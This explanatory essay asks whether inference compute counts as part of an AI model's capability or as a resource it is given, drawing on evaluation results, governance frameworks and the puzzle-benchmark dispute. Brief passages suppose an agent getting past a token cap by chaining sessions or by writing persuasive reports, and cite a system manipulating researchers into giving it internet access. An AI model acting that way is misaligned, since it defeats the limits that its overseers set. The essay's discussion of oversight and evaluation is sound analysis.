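# Inference compute: part of an AI model's capability, or a resource it is given?

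## How inference budgets work and why their classification matters

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained AI model on a task, rather than to train it. Whoever runs the model usually limits this compute in tokens, money, turns or time, and that limit is the inference budget. The budget hardly matters when a chatbot answers a simple question. But the same agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by issuing commands and reading the results, may fail a task on a small budget and solve it on a large one. People who test and govern AI systems disagree about how to describe the extra compute. Some consider it a resource given to the model, some hold that it only reveals a capability the model already had, and others define capability as a curve of performance across budgets.

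### Tokens and what they cost

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per English token. A million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words, well over the length of *War and Peace*.

A model writes one token at a time. The computer runs the text so far through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In practice the system stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the earlier text, but each new token still needs its own pass through the network. Two thousand tokens take about twice as many passes as one thousand, and each pass takes somewhat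 more computation as the text grows. Token counts are therefore the usual measure of inference compute, though a rough one, since a token from a large model generally takes more computation than a token from a small one.

Many of the tokens a current model generates never reach the user. Reasoning tokens are text that the model generates to work through a problem before it answers or acts. OpenAI says a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem, so a two-line reply can follow 20,000 tokens of reasoning. These tokens take up room in the context window (the amount of text a model can work with at one time), and OpenAI bills for them as output even though it does not show them. If a run hits its output cap while the model is still reasoning, the customer can be billed for an empty reply, and a benchmark that scored that reply would mark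 it wrong. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

### Ways of spending more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It can then check a step, find a mistake or drop an approach that isn't working. An agent can also be given more turns, so that it can run a program, read the error message, edit the code and run it again. Both are serial scaling, which means using more compute on one longer attempt, where later steps can build on earlier ones.

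Long attempts eventually outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). OpenAI offers an equivalent that starts once the conversation passes a token count the developer sets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used compaction at 130,000 tokens. This let models with context windows as small as 200,000 tokens keep working through budgets in the millions. The risk is that a summary omits a detail that a later turn needs.

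Parallel scaling spends the compute on several separate attempts at the same task. The attempts can run at the same time, so the extra compute need not mean a longer wait, but no attempt can use what the others find. The system also needs a way to get one final answer from the many attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for the model o1 on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. o1 averaged 74% with a single answer per problem, and scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers and 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function and kept the top one. The last method is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that a selection rule scores highest.

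The benefit of making many attempts depends on the verifier, which is whatever tells right answers from wrong ones, such as a unit test, a proof checker, another model or a person. OpenAI entered a model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The system generated many more candidates than that and chose which to submit based on public test cases, tests the model had written, and a learned score. It earned 213 points, while choosing candidates at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal line, without any selection beforehand, because the contest's own grading separated right programs from wrong ones.

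A verifier can also guide a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one run. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct (or, on one benchmark, given partial credit) and could keep searching. In the other condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge whether it had finished.

### Who sets the limit

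A model's developer sets the range of inference compute that customers can choose from. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide to controlling this on Claude models, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none", so customers cannot turn off its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels and defaults to the middle one.

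None of these levels sets a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort a behavioral signal, not a strict budget. At a low setting, Claude still reasons about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher one. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* likewise describes the levels as relative allowances. The number of tokens a model uses therefore depends partly on how it was trained to respond to the setting and to the difficulty of the task.

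The deployer, the business or programmer who builds something on top of the model, sets most hard limits. On Claude, the deployer sets a maximum number of output tokens for each request, including reasoning, and the response stops there even if the work is unfinished. Google's equivalent cuts off the output without changing how the model allocates its reasoning, even as the limit approaches. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory total for a whole agent task, with a running countdown that the model can use to pace itself, though it may exceed the total. Deployers can also set the limit in money. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how to cap spending on one agent session. The session pauses when it reaches the cap, and the deployer can then raise, lower or remove it.

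Ordinary users have a say too: in the Claude app, Anthropic puts the effort levels in a menu next to the send button.

Evaluators set their own budgets, which vary enormously. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens and lets the agent check how much remains. McFadyen and colleagues report using higher token caps than those typical of published results: 10 million instead of 16,000 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations; 5 million instead of 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields; and 10 million instead of 1 million on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on a simulated attack on a computer network.

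Even two budgets of the same size may differ, because evaluators and developers count tokens differently. An agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so whether the repeated text counts makes a large difference. Anthropic gives the example of a small security audit that takes three requests, in which the model generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of new tool output. Under Anthropic's task budget, this counts as 19,000 tokens, but counting everything sent and generated would give about 36,000. McFadyen and colleagues include input, output and reasoning tokens in their budgets. *Agent in a Bottle* instead weights tokens, so that an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token the system has already processed and stored counts a tenth as much.

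### Reading a scaling curve

An inference scaling curve plots performance against inference compute. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, which means that equal steps along it multiply the budget by the same factor: 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens stand at equal distances. If the curve on such a chart is a straight line, the score S and the budget C are related by

S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

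where a and b are constants. Multiplying C by ten adds b points to the score, whatever the budget was before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 20 points and that a model scores 20% at 1 million tokens.

| Budget (tokens) | Score | Extra tokens for the last 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | |
| 10 million | 40% | 9 million |
| 100 million | 60% | 90 million |
| 1 billion | 80% | 900 million |

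Each gain of 20 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. This exponential rise is easy to miss because the chart's logarithmic horizontal axis turns it into a straight line, which makes the returns look better than they are. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, contrasts this with the familiar chart of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line understates the growth.

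On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published the chart that made such plots familiar, showing o1's accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the logarithm of test-time compute. The compute axis had no numbers, so readers could see the shape of the gain but not how much compute it required.

No such line can stay straight forever, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve on a typical benchmark is S-shaped, and it is nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. A curve can also plateau much earlier, so that more compute no longer noticeably improves performance. A plateau may mean that the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns or a timeout in the test can produce the same flat line. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model would reach with more compute.

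Comparing two models requires whole curves of score against inference compute, or at least curves that overlap. A model whose curve lies further to the left reaches the same scores with a fixed fraction of the other model's compute. Forethought regards a steeper slope or a higher plateau as more impressive progress than a shift to the left. Comparing single points can mislead badly. When OpenAI's o3 beat o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the published results included no budget at which readers could compare the two models directly.

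### The question and what hangs on it

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hard task and a budget of one million tokens, and the model fails. The evaluator then runs the same weights with fifty million tokens, and the model succeeds. Whether the model had the capability when it failed depends on whether inference compute counts as part of its capability or as a resource it is given.

The case is realistic. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million.

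For most purposes, it makes little practical difference whether inference compute is classified as part of a model's capability or as a resource it is given. A company that wants its software fixed can try a larger budget and judge from the result whether it was worth the money. The classification matters more in what this report calls the critical regime, where an AI system's mistakes or misuse could do irreversible harm, such as an attack on a power grid or help with making a pathogen. Trying a larger budget to see what happens is too dangerous there, because the first success might itself be the disaster. Developers and governments have to decide beforehand, using results from tests that were each run with a limited inference budget.

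If the model in the example had the capability all along, the test at one million tokens measured only what the model could do before the tokens ran out. A decision to release the model because it failed would then rest on a test that stopped too early. Evaluators would need to know how large the budget must be before a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability.

If inference compute is a resource the model is given, the first test was sound, because it showed what the model can do with one million tokens. Raising the budget to fifty million is a new grant, like giving the model internet access, and somebody can review, record or refuse it before it takes effect. Safety would then depend a good deal on who controls the budget and whether they can keep control of it. And if capability is a curve plotted against the budget, a rule against releasing models above some capability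 level has no definite meaning unless it includes a budget.

The same choice arises in law. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that depends on how the developer made the model, not on how anyone later uses it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes such a framework as aiming "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If the threshold also counted inference compute, it would depend on how each operator runs the model, and the same weights could be above it at one company and below it at another.

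## The view that compute is a resource granted to the model

Some people consider inference compute a resource because a model that fails at a task with one million tokens may succeed with fifty million, using the same weights. The difference is that someone outside the model raised its token limit. On this view, the extra 49 million tokens are an affordance, meaning a resource or opportunity to act that a system's surroundings or operators give it.

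In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, compared pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to sending a future employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school. He compared inference compute to the time the employee then gets for a task. An employer can ask for a client report in 10 minutes, or allow 100 or 1,000, and the report improves because the employee has time to draft, criticise and revise. The employer provides the extra time, which does not improve the employee's education.

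The analogy also fits the way people pay. A developer pays for training once, although a bigger model costs somewhat more to run, whereas inference compute has to be paid for on every task. Ord imagines a developer who uses inference compute to match the gains from 10,000 times as much pre-training. A system that might have cost $1 an hour to run could then cost $10,000 an hour. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that a user can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one. Pre-training doesn't allow this choice, because scaling it up makes every task more expensive. A deployer can also meter inference compute by the token and cut it off halfway through a task, which nobody can do with what a model learned in training.

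Compute is hard to count as part of the model because someone can have the entire model without the compute to run it. A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything that training put into them, but Ord points out that the thief must still pay to run the model. If good performance takes 100 times as much inference compute, the stolen model may be too expensive to be worth using at scale. It may still suit someone with only a few tasks in mind, such as learning how to obtain a chemical weapon.

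Ord's wording is less clear-cut than his analogy. He writes that scaling inference can increase a model's capabilities, and he suggests that regulators could judge capabilities "assuming significant inference compute budgets". Readers have to look elsewhere for a fully developed version of the resource view.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The vocabulary comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They wrote it to work out what auditors should check before an AI system does harm.

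Their starting point is a boundary. An AI system, in their sense, is a model's weights and architecture plus its "system parameters", which are the standing prompts that a builder attaches to the model and any database from which it retrieves text. Affordances lie outside this boundary. They are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that the system has available. Sharkey and colleagues then distinguish three senses in which a system can do something:

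- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is.

A trained chatbot that is saved but not loaded onto any computer has the absolute capability to chat. It has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability, because somebody must first load and run it. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so this is not one of its contextual capabilities. But if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, which makes six-digit addition a reachable capability.

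The definitions are easy to put in symbols. Write B(A) for the set of things a system could do with the affordances A, and A₀ for the affordances it has now. Then:

contextual = B(A₀)

reachable = B(A) for every A the system could obtain from A₀, taken together

absolute = B(A) for every possible A, taken together

Sharkey and colleagues hold that giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities. This is true by definition, because the last line does not include A₀. Training is different because it changes the system, and with it B. A model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while it learns from a fixed collection of text, even though all it can do at that moment is predict the next piece of text.

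Either kind of growth can make a system more dangerous, so Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to increase with both. One of their main recommendations is that auditors examine any decision to expand a system's affordances, including decisions made long after training.

They never quite state whether inference compute is one of these affordances. They list four things that determine a system's affordances: how widely people distribute it; the interfaces, physical devices and surrounding software it can use; whether it interacts with the world during training; and the guardrails around it. Inference compute is not on the list, but the paper predates reasoning models such as o1, and several of its examples come close to treating compute as an affordance. Their examples of excessive affordances are root access to a supercomputing cluster and unconstrained internet access. A model in cold storage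 has no inference compute at all. Two of their possible guardrails would also restrict inference compute in practice. Blocking prompts that get a model to reason step by step would limit serial scaling, and making a system ask permission before it creates new copies of itself would limit parallel scaling.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has since separated a model's capabilities from its affordances and other sources of risk. It lists "computational power" in the second group, along with rapid inference and parallelisation. The European Commission describes the code as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. In the code's example, however, computational power lets a model work faster, which is not quite the same as letting it work for longer. The code also tells developers to adapt test-time compute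 when measuring the full range of what a model can do, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that companies report flexible token limits in their hacking tests. A developer can consistently treat compute as a resource and adapt it during testing, since an evaluator may grant a resource to see what a system does with it.

### One task, three answers

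If a deployer allows at most one million tokens to the model from the earlier example, which needs fifty million for its task, then solving the task is not among the model's contextual capabilities. It is among its absolute capabilities, and was even before anyone ran the longer test, because the definition covers hypothetical affordances such as a budget of fifty million tokens.

Whether the agent can reach the solution depends on its surroundings. If the cap applies to each session and the agent can open new ones, it might save notes at the end of each session, pick them up in the next, and finish after about fifty sessions. If the run pauses at the cap and a person decides whether to continue, the agent might get more tokens by writing a persuasive progress report. Sharkey and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a system that can communicate only with researchers through a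 single terminal manipulates them into giving it internet access. If the agent has no way around the cap, it can't reach the solution.

| Situation | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in cold storage | No | No | Yes |
| 1 million tokens, no way to get more | No | No | Yes |
| 1 million tokens per session, agent can open new sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 million tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

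So on the resource view, the model "could do it all along" in terms of its absolute capabilities, but not its contextual ones. An evaluator who reports a failure at one million tokens has correctly described the model's contextual capabilities but has shown very little about its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues state that behavioural tests can prove that a system has an absolute capability, but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. They hoped that research on the internal workings of models would eventually do better, for example by showing that a model has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but they judged the methods of the time inadequate.

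### Advice built on the distinction

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, turned the distinction into advice for policymakers in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which addresses the danger that people will lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. They divide the causes into intrinsic factors (the system's capabilities and behavioral tendencies) and extrinsic factors (its deployment setting, affordances and permissions).

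They recommend acting on the extrinsic factors first. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how strong each would have to be. A government waiting for an agreed capability threshold might wait a long time, but an operator can decide today what to connect a system to.

For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask whether the task needs it. If it does, operators should consider every action it makes possible and the harm that could follow, then narrow it with permissions. A permission authorises a particular use of an affordance, so an agent might be allowed to open a social media site and read posts but not publish any. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions the task requires, and weighing what wider permissions would achieve against the oversight that people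 would give up. Operators should also allow for the possibility that a future system will manipulate a poorly informed user into granting more affordances or permissions. They should repeat the whole assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change, with particular care in critical infrastructure, military use and AI research.

Stix and colleagues give internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems as examples of affordances. Their closest example to an inference budget is access to cloud accounts, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself. But the advice is easy to apply to inference budgets too. Before raising the cap in the example from one million tokens to fifty million, the deployer would ask whether the task justifies the increase, what else the agent could do with that much compute, and who may approve the change. In the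 playbook's terms, access to the machines that run the model is probably the affordance, and the token cap is a permission that limits it.

A model with capped compute is not necessarily harmless. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced", and they say that affordances partly determine how much of this it can do in practice. On this definition, a model with a small compute budget keeps any dangerous capability it has but cannot use it. They also expect such restrictions to come under pressure, because a restricted system is less useful. Whether deployers can keep a budget small is a separate problem.

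### The trouble with sampling loops

The boundary between a system and its affordances is hard to apply to some ways of using compute. Scaffolding is software around a model, which might, for example, feed the model's output to a tool or to another copy of the model. Sharkey and colleagues say that the scaffolding program influences the system's affordances, while the scaffolding prompts shape its capabilities. They mention Tree of Thought, in which one model proposes several next steps towards an answer, another evaluates them, and the program pursues only the most promising.

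A simpler loop is best-of-n, in which the model generates, say, 100 answers and a second copy of the model grades them. The program that runs the loop is an affordance, but the second copy's grading instruction is a prompt, so it belongs to the system. Generating 1,000 answers instead therefore grants the system a resource, while writing a better grading prompt makes a system with different absolute capabilities, even if both changes improve the results equally.

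Step-by-step reasoning raises the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues treat a prompt that gets a model to reason in steps as part of the system, and say that systems with such prompts are better at answering questions. But the prompt works by making the model write more before it answers. Ten thousand extra tokens of reasoning would therefore count towards capability if a prompt produced them, but as a resource if a higher cap allowed them. Their discussion of how to limit affordances also includes a guardrail that blocks these prompts.

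A defender of the resource view can repair this by defining the system to include everything that determines how it would behave at a given budget: the weights, the prompts, the loop's code and the rule for choosing an answer. Only the amount of compute, such as the number of tokens or samples, is then an affordance. This departs from Sharkey and colleagues by putting scaffolding programs inside the system, but it keeps their main claim, because going from 100 answers to 1,000 changes the compute granted but not the system. However, evaluators must then specify the loop around "the model" whenever they report what it can do.

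A subtler objection concerns the notes an agent writes as it works. Sharkey and colleagues say that documentation for hacking software, placed in a system's prompt, could give the system dangerous skills that the model did not have. An agent that uses 40 million tokens exploring a network may write very similar documentation for itself. If the supplied documentation changes the system's absolute capabilities, the agent's notes apparently should too, and compute would then have become capability. I think the defender's best reply is that the supplied documentation adds outside information, while the system could already produce the notes if given enough tokens, so its absolute capabilities included them from the start.

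### How much compute is "any"?

That reply depends on the phrase "any hypothetical set of available affordances", which sets no upper limit. Taken literally, the phrase makes the concept of absolute capabilities nearly useless. With unlimited attempts, even random sampling would eventually produce any answer. The hypothetical affordances also include a calculator, a helpful expert and a much stronger AI model, so a weak system that could pass on a question would have the absolute capability to do almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues cannot mean this, since they say that training increases absolute capabilities, and a set that already contained everything could not grow. The definition that Stix and colleagues use has the same problem, because "sufficiently resourced" sets no upper limit either.

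For some tasks, the gap does no harm. Ord reports that current methods of inference scaling often reach plateaus that extra compute cannot exceed, so the evaluator only has to find the plateau. In the employee analogy, this is the point at which more hours stop helping and the employee would need more education. But a plateau found with one method may not hold for the next. Ord also notes that companies keep finding ways to use more compute before performance levels off, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

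Where the curve is still rising, a defender of this view has to choose a limit on compute. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests a way to set one. Developers who sign it must at least match the efforts that relevant misusers could make to get the most out of a model, and must also match its expected use. Absolute capabilities would then be what a system could do with the largest budget that any such person or company could plausibly give it. In its definitions for security planning, the document describes a non-state attacker with up to €1 million to spend on an operation. If tokens cost €10 per million (an invented price), €1 million would buy 100 billion of them, 2,000 times what the task in the example needs.

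This makes the definition usable, but the capabilities are no longer absolute in any ordinary sense. Two evaluators who assumed different attackers could correctly credit the same weights with different absolute capabilities. The capabilities credited to those weights would also change as tokens became cheaper.

The defender could instead leave absolute capabilities to theory and base decisions on contextual and reachable ones, for which the budget is a known number. Compute is still an awkward affordance to audit. Internet access is usually on or off, and a model can work without it, so an evaluator can test the model both ways. Compute varies by degree, and a model with none does nothing, so every test result already includes some grant of compute. A rule requiring an audit of every increase would apply even to one extra token. Sharkey and colleagues propose releasing systems to wider groups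 in stages, with an audit before each stage, and a defender could treat budgets the same way. A deployer with a cap of one million tokens would need test results at ten million before raising the cap to that level, and at 100 million before the next increase.

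## The view that compute reveals a capability the model already has

A mathematician who runs out of time and leaves the last page of an exam blank may still be able to solve the problems on it. Some people think the same about a model that fails at a task with one million tokens and succeeds with fifty million. In their view, the model could do the task all along, and the first run was too short to show it.

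The best argument for this position concerns where the solution comes from. A deployer who connects a model to the internet lets in facts that its weights may not contain. A deployer who raises the token cap adds no fact, hint or tool, so whatever the longer attempt produces must come from the weights and the task. (An agent does learn from the commands it runs, but the same commands were open to it on the smaller budget. It just didn't get that far.)

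This view also fits the everyday meaning of "can". People say a novelist can write a novel even if she couldn't finish one by this evening, because "can" normally allows for the time a task takes. The view is the cautious one when a capability is dangerous, since an evaluator who treats a failure as an unfinished test will run a longer test.

### Success if the model tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a philosophical basis for this view. They adapt an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

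They identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute, which takes in a list of tokens and scores every token that could come next. They treat the rule for picking a token, the prompt and the surrounding software as background conditions of the test. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room and the time Kevin may spend looking at each vase are background conditions. They don't discuss token limits, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, follow their approach and list the inference budget as a background condition, along with tools and hardware.

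Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention. They suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed across all tests of a model is part of the model. Evaluators' budgets range from thousands of tokens to a hundred million, so by that standard the budget is not part of the model.

The evaluator then chooses a range of questions and a standard of success. On this view, the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Reliability matters because a program that picks every token at random could get one answer right by luck, and nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. The model needn't succeed under all conditions, just as Kevin keeps his ability in a dark room where he can't use it.

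That still lets in successes of the wrong kind. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't added anything. So the full definition includes trying:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across questions that call for X, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as an attempt at X.

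Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying", which here implies nothing about a will or intentions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as "+" to "plus". The model that always answers "57" fails because its output never changes. The evaluator repeats the test under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and looks for a set in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

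A model that never tries is a problem for this definition. Suppose that, after safety training, no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can't produce hate speech. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this objection about humans in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin can answer it by requiring that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to X. They also warn evaluators to distrust results when few outputs count as attempts.

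### Failed tries and prevented ones

Suppose a run reaches its token cap before the model answers. Applied literally, the behavioural test doesn't count the blank reply as an attempt, because the reply stays blank when the evaluator changes the numbers in the question. Yet the transcript may contain thousands of tokens of algebra about that question, which looks very much like trying.

The definition requires only that the model succeed reliably under some set of conditions, and a larger token budget is a different set of conditions. If the model reliably solves the task with fifty million tokens, it has the ability, whether the run at one million was a failed attempt or a prevented one.

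The cap works like a content filter in another of Harding and Sharadin's examples. A perfect filter that blocks every harmful output leaves the model's generic ability intact but removes its "deployment-specific" ability, meaning what it can do in that setting. Philosophers call an ability blocked in this way "masked", as when thick bubble wrap around a vase masks a person's ability to break it. The distinction is close to the one Sharkey and colleagues draw between absolute and contextual capabilities. The two camps can therefore agree on every fact about the model in the example. They disagree about which ability should be called a "capability", and so about what an evaluator should report after a failure.

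However, a model that reaches the cap may have failed for another reason. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe a small model they trained on shortened examples of reasoning. Asked a question about the divisors of 284, it worked out the two facts it needed, then repeated them until it reached the cap of 8,192 tokens without giving an answer. With more tokens, it would probably have kept repeating them. To find out whether the cap caused a failure, an evaluator has to read the transcript or, better, run the task again with a higher cap.

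### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it, subject to limits of memory and attention. Most English speakers stumble over the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit squeaked." Given a pencil and a minute, they can use the grammar they already know to work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse squeaked.

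Harding and Sharadin extend the distinction beyond language. They note that a model's results change with the prompt, the sampling method and the way software splits text into tokens, and they think it natural to say that the underlying ability stays the same throughout. They credit Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who applied the distinction to machines in 2020, with the point that the same test conditions can hold back one subject more than another. Firestone was writing about comparisons of humans with animals and with machines. Harding and Sharadin apply his point to comparisons between models, and conclude that a fair test may have to give each model the conditions that suit it best. Giving every model the same token cap may therefore be unfair.

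The analogy is imperfect because the pencil helps the reader apply rules she already knows, while a model may also use its reasoning tokens to find a method it didn't have at the start. Harding and Sharadin hold that prompting a model to reason in steps doesn't affect whether it tries, only how likely a try is to succeed, which is compatible with either description.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

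In June 2025, researchers began arguing over whether the models or the test caused some widely reported failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had given reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

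As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy fell, and past a certain size it collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. If they were right, a larger budget would not have revealed more capability, because the models weren't using the budget they already had.

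*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the models' failures to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the scoring penalised models for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full answer needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is more than the allowance. In some transcripts, a model's output also stopped early with a note that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for solid statistics.

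A full answer for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, which weakens this reply. An earlier draft assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. The revised argument is that models stop on their own well before they run out of tokens.

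Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but stood by the rest. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with about ten disks it came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000. A model that puts a large disk on a small one at move 40 hasn't run out of tokens or stopped to save space. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, describes a failure by Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without a separate reasoning stage. The model made an illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move puzzle, carried on, and wrote at move 63 that it had finished.

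Two more results are evidence against the cap as the cause of the collapse. Performance did not noticeably improve when the prompt supplied the algorithm and the model only had to carry it out. Randomness in picking tokens did not explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks with the randomness turned off, one disk earlier than with it on, when it still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles.

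In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested the output-limit explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks on Tower of Hanoi. On River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution, and the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, although the models in the Apple tests had mostly failed with three pairs in a boat that size. That failure therefore seems specific to the models Apple tested.

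So each side was partly right. Impossible puzzles explain the River Crossing failures at six pairs and above, and the token limit is enough to explain the Tower of Hanoi failures at 13 disks and above. Between eight and 12 disks, the models of early 2025 mostly tried and failed. Lawsen's short programs don't overturn this, because a model that can write a program may still be unable to list a thousand correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether models could list the moves, and compare themselves to a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand without needing the answers. They also think that standard solutions to these puzzles were probably in the training data. If the models were recalling a program from that data, their success would be a coincidence in Harding and Sharadin's sense, like Kevin recognising vases whose labels he has memorised.

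### Lower caps on the same answers

The Apple dispute was hard to settle partly because each new test changed the prompt, the puzzle or the model as well as the output limit. In September 2026, Zeng and colleagues published an analysis that varied only the limit. They ran six models on four sets of competition mathematics problems with a limit of 256,000 tokens, which in practice constrained none of them. Without running the models again, they then applied lower limits to the finished answers, counting any answer over the limit as wrong and leaving the other marks unchanged. Any difference in score is therefore due to the limit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three of the six models.

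| Model | Average tokens per answer | 256K cap | 32K | 16K | 8K | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-3B | 8,619 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 27.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 |

With a cap of 8,000 tokens, Qwen-3.6-Plus fails 61.5% of the problems. It had solved about seven-eighths of those when it had enough tokens to finish. An evaluator who saw only the 8,000-token score would badly underestimate the model.

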